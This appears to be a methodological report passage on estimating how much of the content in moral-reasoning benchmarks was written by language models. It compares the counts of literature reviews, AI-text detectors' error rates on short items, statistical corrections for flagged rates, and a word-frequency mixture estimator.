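Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of benchmarks contain items generated by language models. Later, in a warning about unrepresentative data, they write that the makers of 47.5% generated synthetic examples to increase the size of their benchmarks. Both figures can be correct only if "synthetic" includes examples that were not generated by language models.

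The larger figure, 47.5%, probably includes items that an ordinary program produced from templates. Bean and colleagues posted their coded data on Hugging Face, with one code for items generated by language models and another for "procedurally-generated" items. RobustLR, a set of logic problems built from templates, has only the procedural code, as does IELM, which draws on a database of facts. Of 19 benchmarks in the posted data, five (26%) have the language-model code and eight (42%) have at least one of the two codes. These shares are fairly close to 31.2% and 47.5%, but 19 benchmarks are too few to confirm the explanation. Counting both codes in the complete file should show whether it is correct.

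The denominator of the percentages is also unclear. No whole number of articles out of 445 gives 47.5% (211 gives 47.4% and 212 gives 47.6%), but 216 out of 455 does. The answers to two of the codebook's questions also add up to 455. The file may contain ten more entries than the review has articles. This would barely change either share, but it could confuse anyone who tries to reproduce them.

For machine-written items, 31.2% is the better figure to cite because it comes from a code for such items. It is still approximate, since when two reviewers coded the same article, the sources they ticked overlapped by only 54% on average.

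Two of the five benchmarks with the language-model code contain machine-written text because it is their subject. RAGTruth contains about 18,000 language-model answers in which annotators marked invented content. TGEA contains machine-written Chinese sentences in which crowdworkers marked and corrected errors. Human writers could not have supplied this material, so counting it as a replacement for human writing would be misleading.

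In several moral datasets, the machine-written text may be the subject of the test rather than a substitute for human text. Clausen and colleagues describe the model's part as generating responses to queries in five of the 21 datasets with machine-written items. One is the Moral Integrity Corpus, for which researchers collected chatbot replies and had people write down the moral rules behind them. If these five are not counted, the share of datasets with machine-written items falls from 47% to 36%. They still meet the definition of machine-written used here, but an audit should record which role the machine text has.

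Translations are another source of disagreement. Bean and colleagues' codebook gives translation as an example of modifying an earlier benchmark, so the 31.2% could leave out machine-translated benchmarks. Clausen and colleagues count HistoiresMorales, the French translation, but list only human sources for MMMLU and Global-MMLU, which are translations of MMLU. An auditor would have to check whether people or models translated them. If models translated both and also wrote the unexplained part of BiGGen Bench, the number of moral datasets with machine-made content would rise from 24 to 27 (60%).

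### The rise since 2023

Two of the ten moral datasets dated 2022 or earlier contain machine-made content, compared with 22 of the 35 (63%) dated 2023 to 2025. If the date made no difference, the ten earliest datasets would include two or fewer of the 24 datasets with machine-made content only about 2% of the time, so the increase is probably real despite the small numbers. The dates are those of the papers that Clausen and colleagues cite, and some datasets came out earlier. BIG-bench, for example, is dated 2023 but first appeared in 2022. Counting it under 2022 would change the figures only slightly, to two of 11 and 22 of 34.

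Machine-made labels came later than machine-written items. None of the ten early datasets has them, but nine of the later 35 do (26%).

Both early datasets with machine-written items used openly available models. Of the 22 datasets since then, 16 have relied on closed models, which only the company that owns them can run. This makes auditing harder, because if the company withdraws a model, auditors can't generate new text from it for comparison.

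The yearly figures don't rise steadily. Machine-made content appears in six of 11 datasets from 2023, 11 of 13 from 2024 and five of 11 from 2025. The fall in 2025 could suggest that researchers are returning to human-written items, but the datasets without machine content don't support this. There are eight of them in 2024 and 2025 combined. Seven reuse or build on older human material:

- MMMLU and Global-MMLU translate MMLU.
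- WorldValuesBench and IndieValueCatalog use answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.
- MoralBench uses questionnaires and vignettes from moral psychology.
- DFAR builds on ETHICS.
- A dataset by Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen uses vignettes from earlier studies.

The eighth is BiGGen Bench, whose sources are mostly unknown. So none of the survey's 24 datasets from 2024 and 2025 appears to consist of new items that people are known to have written without a model. Machine writing seems to have become the normal method for moral datasets with new content, even though its share across all datasets is only a little over half.

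Röttger and colleagues found that 57.6% of the safety datasets from 2024 took some or all of their content from older datasets, up from 23.3% in 2023. Reuse can preserve human writing, but it can also hide machine writing. If a dataset copies items from a machine-written one and its own paper never mentions a model, a coder who reads only that paper will miss that those items are machine-written.

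Reuse also seems to lower the share somewhat. Machine-made content appears in 13 of the 27 moral datasets that borrow from one another or share material (48%), and in 11 of the 18 independent ones (61%). With so few datasets, the difference could easily be chance, but one would expect reuse to lower the share because most of the borrowed material came from people.

### Why repository tags undercount

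Hugging Face and Zenodo, a general archive for research data, let uploaders add descriptive tags to a dataset. Counting the datasets tagged "synthetic" takes minutes, while coding papers takes weeks. But the result will be much too low, because a dataset gets the tag only if its uploader thinks to add it. Let $\pi$ be the true share of datasets with machine-made content and $t$ the fraction of those datasets that have the tag. If nobody tags a human-made dataset by mistake, the share with the tag is

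$$\pi_{\text{tag}} = t\,\pi$$

Suppose half of all moral datasets contain machine-made content and uploaders tag one in ten of these. Counting tags would then give a share of 5%. To correct that figure, an auditor would need to know $t$, the fraction of datasets with machine-made content that uploaders tag. Estimating $t$ means reading the papers for a sample of untagged datasets, and the auditor could instead use that sample to estimate the share directly.

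Uploaders are probably least likely to tag the mixed cases, which are also the most common. Someone who wrote 500 scenarios and had a model paraphrase or label them may not think of the result as synthetic. A tag on the whole dataset also doesn't show whether it refers to the items or the labels.

Repositories are incomplete sampling frames too. Röttger and colleagues found that 72 of their 144 safety datasets were available only on GitHub, so a search of Hugging Face alone would have missed them, whatever their tags.

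Counting "synthetic" tags across a repository can also overstate the amount of data written by language models, because the word has an older, broader meaning that includes the output of physics simulations and template-filling programs. Tags are more useful for a single dataset. If the uploader of a moral benchmark has tagged it as synthetic, the auditor has good reason to look for a generation prompt in its files.

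### Are moral benchmarks different?

At first sight, machine-made content looks much more common in moral benchmarks (53%) than in benchmarks generally (31.2%). But the first figure includes labels and altered items, and it extends to 2025. The figures become more comparable in three steps:

1. Leaving out the three moral datasets where models supplied only labels reduces the count from 24 to 21 of 45 (47%).
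2. Leaving out the five where a model only altered existing items reduces it to 16 of 45 (36%).
3. Leaving out datasets from 2025, which Bean and colleagues didn't cover, gives 13 of 34 (38%).

The remaining gap is seven percentage points. With 34 moral datasets, the margin of error is about ±16 points, so these figures don't show that researchers who make moral benchmarks use models more than others do. The second step is the least certain, because some of Bean and colleagues' reviewers may have ticked "LLM-generated" for items that a model had only rewritten. If they always did, the figure to compare with 31.2% would be 17 of 34 (50%), and moral benchmarks would probably differ from others.

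Most of the gap between the two reviews therefore comes from their different definitions. Very little comes from date, because both cover mainly recent work. Among the moral datasets, though, the share with any machine-made content rises over time from 20% to 63%. The effect of subject is the hardest to isolate. Safety datasets appear more likely than the others to come entirely from models, but Röttger and colleagues didn't count partial use, while the other two reviews recorded every source of a dataset, including minor ones.

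All three reviews count by dataset. A share by item would depend heavily on WorldValuesBench, which has 21.5 million multiple-choice prompts that a program created from people's survey answers. Even if the other 44 moral datasets together contained a million machine-written items, these would be less than 5% of the total. An auditor who wants a share by item will need to report it with and without this dataset.

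## Running text detectors on individual items

A text detector can, at least in principle, find machine writing that an auditor would miss by coding only what papers report, because it scores the text itself. The auditor can run it on every item in a benchmark. Two rates describe how well it works: *sensitivity*, the fraction of machine-written texts it flags, and the *false positive rate*, the fraction of human-written texts it flags.

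Researchers have run detectors on crowdworkers' answers and Reddit posts, but nobody seems to have published a detector audit of a collection of moral benchmarks. The evidence on detectors' accuracy therefore comes from other kinds of text, such as news, product reviews, academic papers and web pages.

### Detectors that measure predictability

A language model processes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. When a model writes, it mostly picks tokens with high probabilities, while people pick improbable ones more often. The simplest detectors use this difference. They run a text $x$ of $L$ tokens through a language model and average how improbable each token was:

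$$\log \text{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

PPL stands for perplexity, and a low value suggests a machine author.

Perplexity also depends on the subject, which makes it unreliable on its own. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a paragraph GPT-4 wrote about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, which has high perplexity because the detector doesn't have the prompt that asked for such an odd subject. Moral items probably cause errors in both directions. A bizarre dilemma will look human even if a model wrote it, while "I broke into a building", the crowdworker's sentence from ETHICS, is so ordinary that it could look machine-written.

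DetectGPT (2023) compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. If a model wrote the original, most alterations make it less probable, because the original wording was already close to the most probable one. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, describes machine text as lying on a local maximum. Alterations to a human text raise its probability about as often as they lower it. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar measure with less computation by sampling alternative tokens at each position instead of rewriting the passage many times.

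Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues introduced, corrects for the subject by using two closely related language models. It first computes the text's log-perplexity under model 1. It then computes the *cross-perplexity*, which measures how surprising model 2's predictions are to model 1 at each position, averaged over all the tokens $v$ that could have come next:

$$\log \text{X-PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p_1(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p_2(v \mid x_{<i})$$

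The score is the ratio of the two:

$$B(x) = \frac{\log \text{PPL}(x)}{\log \text{X-PPL}(x)}$$

An unusual subject raises both log-perplexity and log cross-perplexity, so their ratio, the Binoculars score, changes little. The capybara paragraph has a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Hans and colleagues label any text scoring below 0.901 as machine-written, so Binoculars classifies this paragraph correctly. They report that it detects over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but these are the developers' own figures.

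Famous texts are a problem for every detector of this kind, because language models have memorized them and predict them easily. Binoculars gives the US Constitution a score of 0.76, and it classified three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested as machine-written. Moral benchmarks contain many widely copied items, such as trolley problems and questionnaire statements, so a detector may flag some of the items whose human origin is best documented. Benchmarks that have been online for years may have the same problem. Auditors can partly avoid it by choosing scoring models trained before the dataset was released, but this won't help with vignettes that are decades old.

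### Trained classifiers

The other main kind of detector is a neural network trained on texts of known origin to tell human writing from machine writing. It outputs a score for each new text. Pangram is a commercial detector of this kind. Its developers use "hard negative mining", in which they find human texts that the network wrongly flags and add them to the training data. For long documents, Pangram scores segments separately and combines the results into one label.

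Descriptions of GPTZero, another commercial detector, differ. Epoch AI, a research institute that tested three detectors in 2026, says it relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes it as a classifier that runs sentence by sentence. The two descriptions may fit different versions, but outsiders can't check because the program is closed. If GPTZero does use burstiness, one-sentence items are harder for it to classify because they leave little room for variation.

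Two good detectors can give quite different shares for the same texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as machine-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles, with a kappa of 0.764. But GPTZero flagged only 402 of the 1,000, so the machine-written share would be 50% by Pangram and 40% by GPTZero. An auditor can't report either figure as the true share without knowing each detector's error rates.

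### Setting the threshold

Classifying an item as human-written or machine-written requires a threshold for the detector's score. A looser threshold flags more machine text but also more human text. One common choice is the threshold that maximizes sensitivity minus the false positive rate, a difference known as Youden's J. Another is to set a maximum acceptable false positive rate and accept the resulting sensitivity.

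To fix the false positive rate, an auditor needs scores for a set of human texts similar to the ones under study. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, use a simple rule. Given $m$ human reference texts, and a detector on which higher scores suggest a machine, they compute

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of reference texts that score at least as high})}{m + 1}$$

and flag the text if $p$ is at most the chosen rate. At 1%, this takes at least 99 reference texts, and with exactly 99 a text has to score higher than all of them. The rule keeps the average false positive rate at or below the chosen level, provided the new human texts come from the same population as the reference texts.

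A detector's false positive rate often changes when it is run on a different kind of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open version of Pangram to a 1% false positive rate on human benchmark texts. It then flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, when machine text was very rare. The right threshold also varies with genre. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, calculated the threshold with the highest Youden's J for each of six genres. On Pangram's scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. A threshold from a vendor's website or an essay study therefore may not suit one-sentence moral judgements.

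Auditors also have to decide in advance how to treat intermediate verdicts, because GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT came out. False positives were rare when the researchers counted only "AI" labels. When they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

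### Accuracy on longer passages

Vendors' figures need separate treatment because vendors choose the test texts and the competitors. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), from Pangram's developers, reports 99% accuracy for their product. It also reports that GPTZero missed 10% of machine-written texts and that Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

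Jabarian and Imas, two economists with no declared conflict of interest, found a smaller gap between Pangram and its competitors. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from novels, news, blogs, résumés and two kinds of review, and had GPT-4.1, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set. Pangram flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the machine ones for any genre and model. GPTZero's highest rates were 2.4% and 7%, and Originality.ai's were 2.2% and 4.5%. Both competitors did better than in Pangram's report, though the versions also differed. These results somewhat overstate the accuracy of all three detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7%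 of the machine ones, depending on which model wrote them.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Its 495 human passages came from 99 authors and dated from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine passages, some from a short prompt and others after being shown five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

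| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Machine passages missed, short prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Machine passages missed, style imitation | 10% | 11% | 18% |

The last row matters for moral benchmarks because their makers often show the model human-written examples. A test that uses only short prompts could therefore overstate a detector's sensitivity to items written from such examples. But most of the misses were in scientific writing. Fiction is probably the closest of Epoch AI's genres to a moral scenario, and there Pangram missed 1% of the imitations and GPTZero missed 2%.

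Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing tasks can also detect machine text accurately, even when someone has tried to disguise it. They ran several detectors on their articles too. According to a passage quoted by eSchool News (2025), Pangram was nearly perfect, while GPTZero did much worse on articles generated by o1-Pro, then a new model. An audit could have frequent ChatGPT users check a sample of items, but their accuracy on moral items would need its own test, because a full article offers many more clues than a two-sentence dilemma.

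### Accuracy on one or two sentences

Many moral items are much shorter than any passage in Epoch AI's test. Janga and Zhan measured how three predictability detectors perform as text gets shorter. They took human text from Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, had two small open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) write on the same topics, and cut every passage to its first 10 to 200 tokens. Ten tokens are seven or eight words. The first two columns of results show sensitivity with a separate threshold for each length, set for a 5% false positive rate. The "log-likelihood" detector uses plain predictability. The last column shows Binoculars' false positive rate when a threshold set on 200-token texts is used at every length.

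| Tokens | Sensitivity, Binoculars | Sensitivity, log-likelihood | False positives, Binoculars with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% | 6.8% |

On 10-token texts, the log-likelihood detector flagged a smaller fraction of machine texts (3.7%) than of human ones (4.8%), so it was useless. Binoculars did better but still missed almost nine in ten machine texts.

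The last column has a simple explanation. These scores are averages over tokens, and averages over fewer tokens vary more, so more human texts cross a fixed threshold by chance. If a threshold gives a false positive rate $\alpha$ at $n_0$ tokens, and the average human score doesn't change with length, the rate at $n$ tokens is

$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point that a fraction $\alpha$ of that distribution exceeds. For a 5% threshold set at 200 tokens, the formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens, fairly close to the measured 29%. The log-likelihood detector had the opposite error. Short texts look less predictable because the model has little context, so the average human score shifts away from the threshold, and the false positive rate fell to 1%. An auditor can't guess which way a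 detector will go without testing it at the length of the items.

Trained classifiers seem to do much better on short text. Jabarian and Imas separately tested detectors on passages of under 50 words, about 160 written by humans and about 160 by each model. Across all genres and models combined, Pangram missed about 2% of the machine passages and GPTZero about 9%. Pangram's false positive rate was at most 2.5% in any genre. Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short.

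The two studies aren't directly comparable. Jabarian and Imas's machine texts were complete reviews, blog posts and news passages written by commercial models. These probably have a more recognizable style than the first ten tokens of a passage by a small open model. Moral items are also complete texts, which is reason for some optimism about classifiers. But a statement like "It is wrong to lie to a friend" is so short that it can show almost no style, and neither study included anything like it.

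Length also made a large difference in other tests. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested its own new detector on the same texts cut to three lengths. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector's sensitivity was 40% at 64 tokens, 63% at 128 and 80% at 256. In *EnsemJudge* (2026), a study of Chinese text, accuracy improved with length up to about 500 characters and then levelled off. Training a detector on short texts helped considerably, so a classifier trained on moral items might do better than any current product.

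### Items that are especially easy to misjudge

Templates produce groups of nearly identical items, and a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge the rest. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that something in the sites' templates triggered them. OffTheRails has 400 items but only 50 scenarios, so a detector's verdicts on them would be closer to 50 independent observations than to 400. For template-based datasets, auditors should test one item per scenario.

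Detectors miss more machine-written text when it isn't in English. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, the open Pangram model flagged only 36% of non-English machine texts, and Binoculars flagged 15%. Pangram 4, the commercial version, flagged 71% of the same texts. Pages that mixed English with another language produced false positives. The open Pangram model flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022, while Binoculars flagged 2.8%. None of these figures comes from machine translations of human text, so we don't know how often a detector would flag items in a dataset like HistoiresMorales.

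An item counts as machine-written if a model produced any of its wording, but detectors differ in how often they flag text that is only partly machine-written. Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013–2015 after a model had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Neither flagged any of the originals. If a benchmark's makers wrote every dilemma and then had a chatbot polish the English, one detector could therefore flag most of the items and another fewer than half. Rewriting a machine draft generally makes it harder to detect, so detectors may miss items that people revised heavily.

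Detectors have often wrongly flagged people writing in a second language. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. More recent results depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and several older methods flagged nearly all of them. After professional editors had improved the English, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose to 32%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%. People wrote both versions, so style alone changed the verdicts. Turnitin, which sells a detector, has reported that its gap between native and non-native writers exists only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification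 of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most moral items are shorter than that, so the gap could still affect them even if the claim is right.

Sensitivity also depends on which model wrote the text. A detector can have trouble with models newer than itself, as GPTZero did with o1-Pro, although all three detectors in Epoch AI's test flagged nearly everything that 2026 models wrote from a short prompt. Older models matter at least as much for this audit, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the existing moral items. The open Pangram model flagged 72% of the machine texts in RAID, a benchmark that uses mostly 2023-era models. A detector's results on the latest models therefore don't establish its sensitivity to a dataset from 2023.

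### From the flagged rate to the true share

The fraction of items that a detector flags is not the machine-written share, because it includes false positives and leaves out missed items. Let $\pi$ be the true share, $S$ the sensitivity and $F$ the false positive rate. The detector flags a fraction $S$ of the machine-written items and a fraction $F$ of the human ones, so the flagged rate is

$$q = S\,\pi + F\,(1 - \pi)$$

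Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{S - F}$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 18% of the items in a collection. If its false positive rate is 0.05, the estimated share of machine-written items is (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 17.3%. But if the false positive rate is 0.15, the estimate falls to (0.18 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) = 4.6%. If the flagged rate is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative share. The auditor should then report zero and check whether the human reference texts resemble the items.

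The false positive rate also strongly affects how likely a flagged item is to be machine-written. In this example, about 77% of flagged items are machine-written if the rate is 0.05, but only about 21% are if it is 0.15.

### How uncertain the corrected share is

Auditors have to estimate $S$ and $F$ from reference texts, and a small reference set adds a lot of uncertainty. With $n$ items under study, $m_0$ human reference texts and $m_1$ machine ones, the standard error of the corrected share is approximately

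$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{S-F}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2F(1-F)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2S(1-S)}{m_1}}$$

If the auditor in the example with the 5% false positive rate ran the detector on 1,000 items, 100 human reference texts and 100 machine ones, the standard error would be 3.0 percentage points and the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 23%. If the auditor treated the two error rates as exactly known, the interval would appear to run from 14% to 20%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the human reference texts, because most of the items are human. Using 1,000 human reference texts instead of 100 would narrow the margin from ±6 points to ±4.

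Short items are difficult because the formula divides the standard error by $S - F$ (Youden's J), which is tiny when a detector barely works. At 20 tokens, Binoculars has a sensitivity of 0.13 at a false positive rate of 0.05, so the estimate of a true 30% share would have a margin of about ±25 points, even with 1,000 items and 1,000 reference texts of each kind. Estimating the share of the whole dataset from its word use may work better in such cases, since that method doesn't require classifying each item.

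None of this includes the error from using unsuitable reference texts, which may well be larger. In Janga and Zhan's data, one log-likelihood threshold for 50-token texts gave a false positive rate of 5% overall, but 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. Unsuitable reference texts can also distort estimates of sensitivity. Some of Visokay and colleagues' test texts came from the same collection as the open Pangram model's training data. Including them would have raised the model's estimated sensitivity to fully machine-written English from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered the estimated share of machine-written pages by roughly a fifth.

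Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false positives, provided they work differently. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars and the open Pangram model on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Only 0.3% of the pages were flagged by both, about what one would expect if the detectors' errors were unrelated. Of the machine texts in RAID, 58% were flagged by both. An auditor can treat the pair as a single detector that flags a text only when both do, and use its false positive and detection rates in the correction. Two versions of Pangram would be a poor pair because they tend to miss the same texts.

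### A protocol for moral items

1. **Sort the items.** Separate them by component, language and length, and take one item per template or scenario. Leave out famous vignettes and standard questionnaire statements, whose origin is already known.

2. **Collect human reference items.** Use moral items written before 2020, in the same format and of the same length as the items under study. Dated forum posts and lesser-known vignettes from psychology papers are good sources. The crowdworkers' examples in ETHICS date from spring 2020, slightly after the cutoff, but they are probably safe too. Include writers with different language backgrounds if possible.

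3. **Generate machine reference items.** Use the models and prompts that benchmark makers have described, with and without human examples, and match the length and format again. If a company has withdrawn a model, use published items that it is known to have written, such as the GPT-3.5 dilemmas in *Right vs. Right*.

4. **Set the threshold and measure the error rates.** Set a threshold for each length band on half of the human reference items. Measure the false positive rate on the other half and the sensitivity on the machine items. Janga and Zhan found that, with a 5% target, the actual false positive rate could be off by about four points with 100 human texts but by less than one point with 1,500. Record the detector's version and keep the raw scores, because companies update detectors without notice.

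5. **Stop where the detector doesn't work.** If sensitivity is barely above the false positive rate for a length band, report that the items are too short to judge. Joining several items from one component into a longer passage might help, but the reference items would have to be joined in the same way, and the verdict would apply to the whole group.

6. **Report a range.** Correct the flagged rate separately for each length band and combine the results in proportion to the number of items. Repeat the calculation with different human reference sets and a second detector. If plausible false positive rates run from 0.05 to 0.15, the answer in the earlier example is "about 5% to 17%", before adding the sampling error.

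7. **Don't accuse a single dataset on a detector score alone.** A human-written dataset with an unusual style can have a false positive rate far above the average for the reference set, and a large number of items won't correct for that. A high flagged rate is a good reason to search the dataset's files for generation prompts and to ask its makers how they wrote the items.

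## Estimating the share of a whole dataset from word use and style

Even when items are too short for a detector to classify, an auditor may still be able to estimate how many of them a model wrote. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human-written items and 20% of machine-written ones, and half of a dataset is machine-written. An item that contains the word has a 91% chance of being machine-written, but only 11% of items contain it. The rest have a 45% chance, which is close to the 50% for the dataset as a whole. The word's frequency across the whole dataset is more useful. It would be about 2% if people had written every item and 20% if a model had, so 11% suggests that each wrote about half.

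The published tests described below used peer reviews, scientific papers and other professional writing, so their error figures may not hold for moral items.

### The mixture estimate

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed a method that uses many words at once. They wanted to know how much of the peer reviewing at machine-learning conferences came from ChatGPT. They treated the reviews as a mixture in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the sentences is machine-written, and estimated $\alpha$ in four steps:

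1. **Build two reference corpora.** The human corpus consisted of reviews from 2018 to 2022 for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For the machine corpus, they gave GPT-4 papers and reviewing instructions and had it write the reviews.
2. **Estimate word probabilities.** For each word $t$, they calculated the fraction of human sentences that contain it, $p(t)$, and the fraction of machine sentences that do, $q(t)$. They used only adjectives, which gave the most stable results, and removed technical terms.
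3. **Calculate each sentence's likelihood under both corpora.** The likelihood of a sentence $x$ under the human corpus is

$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \prod_{t \notin x} \bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr)$$

and $Q(x)$ is the same product with $q(t)$ in place of $p(t)$.

4. **Choose the share that fits best.** The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl((1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\bigr)$$

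The likelihoods ignore word order and treat words as independent, which they aren't. The method therefore needs testing on mixtures whose true share is known.

Liang and colleagues also proved a limit on the sampling error. If $P$ and $Q$ are exactly right, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\alpha - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{\kappa\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

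where $\hat\alpha$ is the estimate and $\kappa$ measures how much the two corpora differ. Four times as many sentences halve this limit. More sentences don't help if $P$ or $Q$ is wrong.

### Accuracy on mixtures of known share

Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of reviews from before ChatGPT's release and reviews written by GPT-4, with the true GPT-4 share ranging from 0% to 25%. No estimate was off by more than 2.4 percentage points, but the estimates were slightly high for small shares and slightly low for large ones. On ICLR reviews, a true 0% came out as 1.6% and a true 25% as 23.3%. If this trend continued, a true 80% would come out as about 71%. Since some moral benchmarks are mostly or entirely machine-written, an auditor should test mixtures over the full range from 0% to 100%.

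The choice of words made a surprisingly large difference. The table shows the largest error on the known mixtures and the estimates for two sets of real reviews written after ChatGPT's release. EMNLP is a conference on language processing.

| Words used | Largest error in the tests (points) | ICLR 2024 | EMNLP 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 2.4 | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Adverbs | 5.1 | 9.1% | 11.7% |
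| Verbs | 4.7 | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| Nouns | 5.8 | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The published margins of error for the four EMNLP estimates cover only sampling error. Each margin is at most 0.6 points, yet the estimates range from 11.7% to 25.5%. They may also vary more because their human baseline came from a different conference. An audit of moral items should therefore repeat the estimate with several word classes and report the spread.

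The error also depends on how well the machine-written reference corpus matches the text being tested. When GPT-4 wrote the test reviews from a different prompt, the largest error rose to 3.9 points. When GPT-3.5 wrote the reference reviews and GPT-4 wrote the test reviews, it rose to 5.4 points, and every estimate was too high.

The method measures substantial machine writing and mostly misses light editing. After ChatGPT proofread human ICLR reviews, the estimate rose only from 1.5% to 2.2%. But when a model expanded short outlines of human reviews into full text, the estimates stayed within 4.5 percentage points of the true share. So the method would probably count dilemmas that a person outlined and a model wrote up, but not those in which a chatbot only corrected the grammar.

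Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, extended the method to consumer complaints, job postings and press releases. Its error on corporate press releases stayed below 3.3 points. This suggests the method can work outside science, provided each kind of text has its own reference corpora.

### Sentences or items

Estimating $\alpha$ from sentences gives the share of sentences a model wrote. The share of machine-written items can be much higher, because an item counts as machine-written if a model wrote any of it. For ICLR 2024 reviews, the estimate was 10.6% using sentences as the unit and 16.3% using whole reviews.

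Two studies of PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers, show how much such estimates can differ, even for the same year, 2025. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, estimated that on average 19% of a paper's text was machine-written. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that 77% of papers showed signs of a model's help. The studies used different methods and selections of papers, but much of the gap is probably because the first measured the share of text and the second measured the share of papers.

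*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) calculated $\alpha$ for each conference paper and review and classified those above 15% as machine-assisted. Using a cutoff this way makes the method a detector of individual documents, with false positives and missed texts. A moral item of one or two sentences contains too few words for its own estimate, so the smallest sensible unit is a component of a dataset.

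### A one-word example

With a single word, the best-fitting share has a simple formula. If the word appears in a fraction $p$ of human items, $q$ of machine items and $f$ of the items under study, then

$$\alpha = \frac{f - p}{q - p}$$

For the word at the start of this section, the formula gives (0.11 − 0.02)/(0.20 − 0.02) = 0.5. It is the same formula that corrects a detector's flagged rate, with the word treated as a detector with 20% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate.

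If the human rate is really 5%, the estimated share falls to (0.11 − 0.05)/(0.20 − 0.05) = 0.4. The table shows how the estimate changes with the human and machine rates when the word appears in 11% of the target items.

| Human rate | Machine rate 15% | Machine rate 20% | Machine rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 50% | 32% |
| 5% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| 8% | 43% | 25% | 14% |

The same word count is thus compatible with shares from 14% to 69%. Holzwarth and colleagues point out a similar gap in real data, where two studies estimated machine use in the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18% because they had used different prompts and models to generate their machine-written samples.

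Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Even if both rates are exactly right, the 50% estimate has a margin of error of about ±11 points with 1,000 target items and about ±3 points with 10,000. Using many words reduces this margin, which is the main advantage of the full method.

### When the human baseline is wrong

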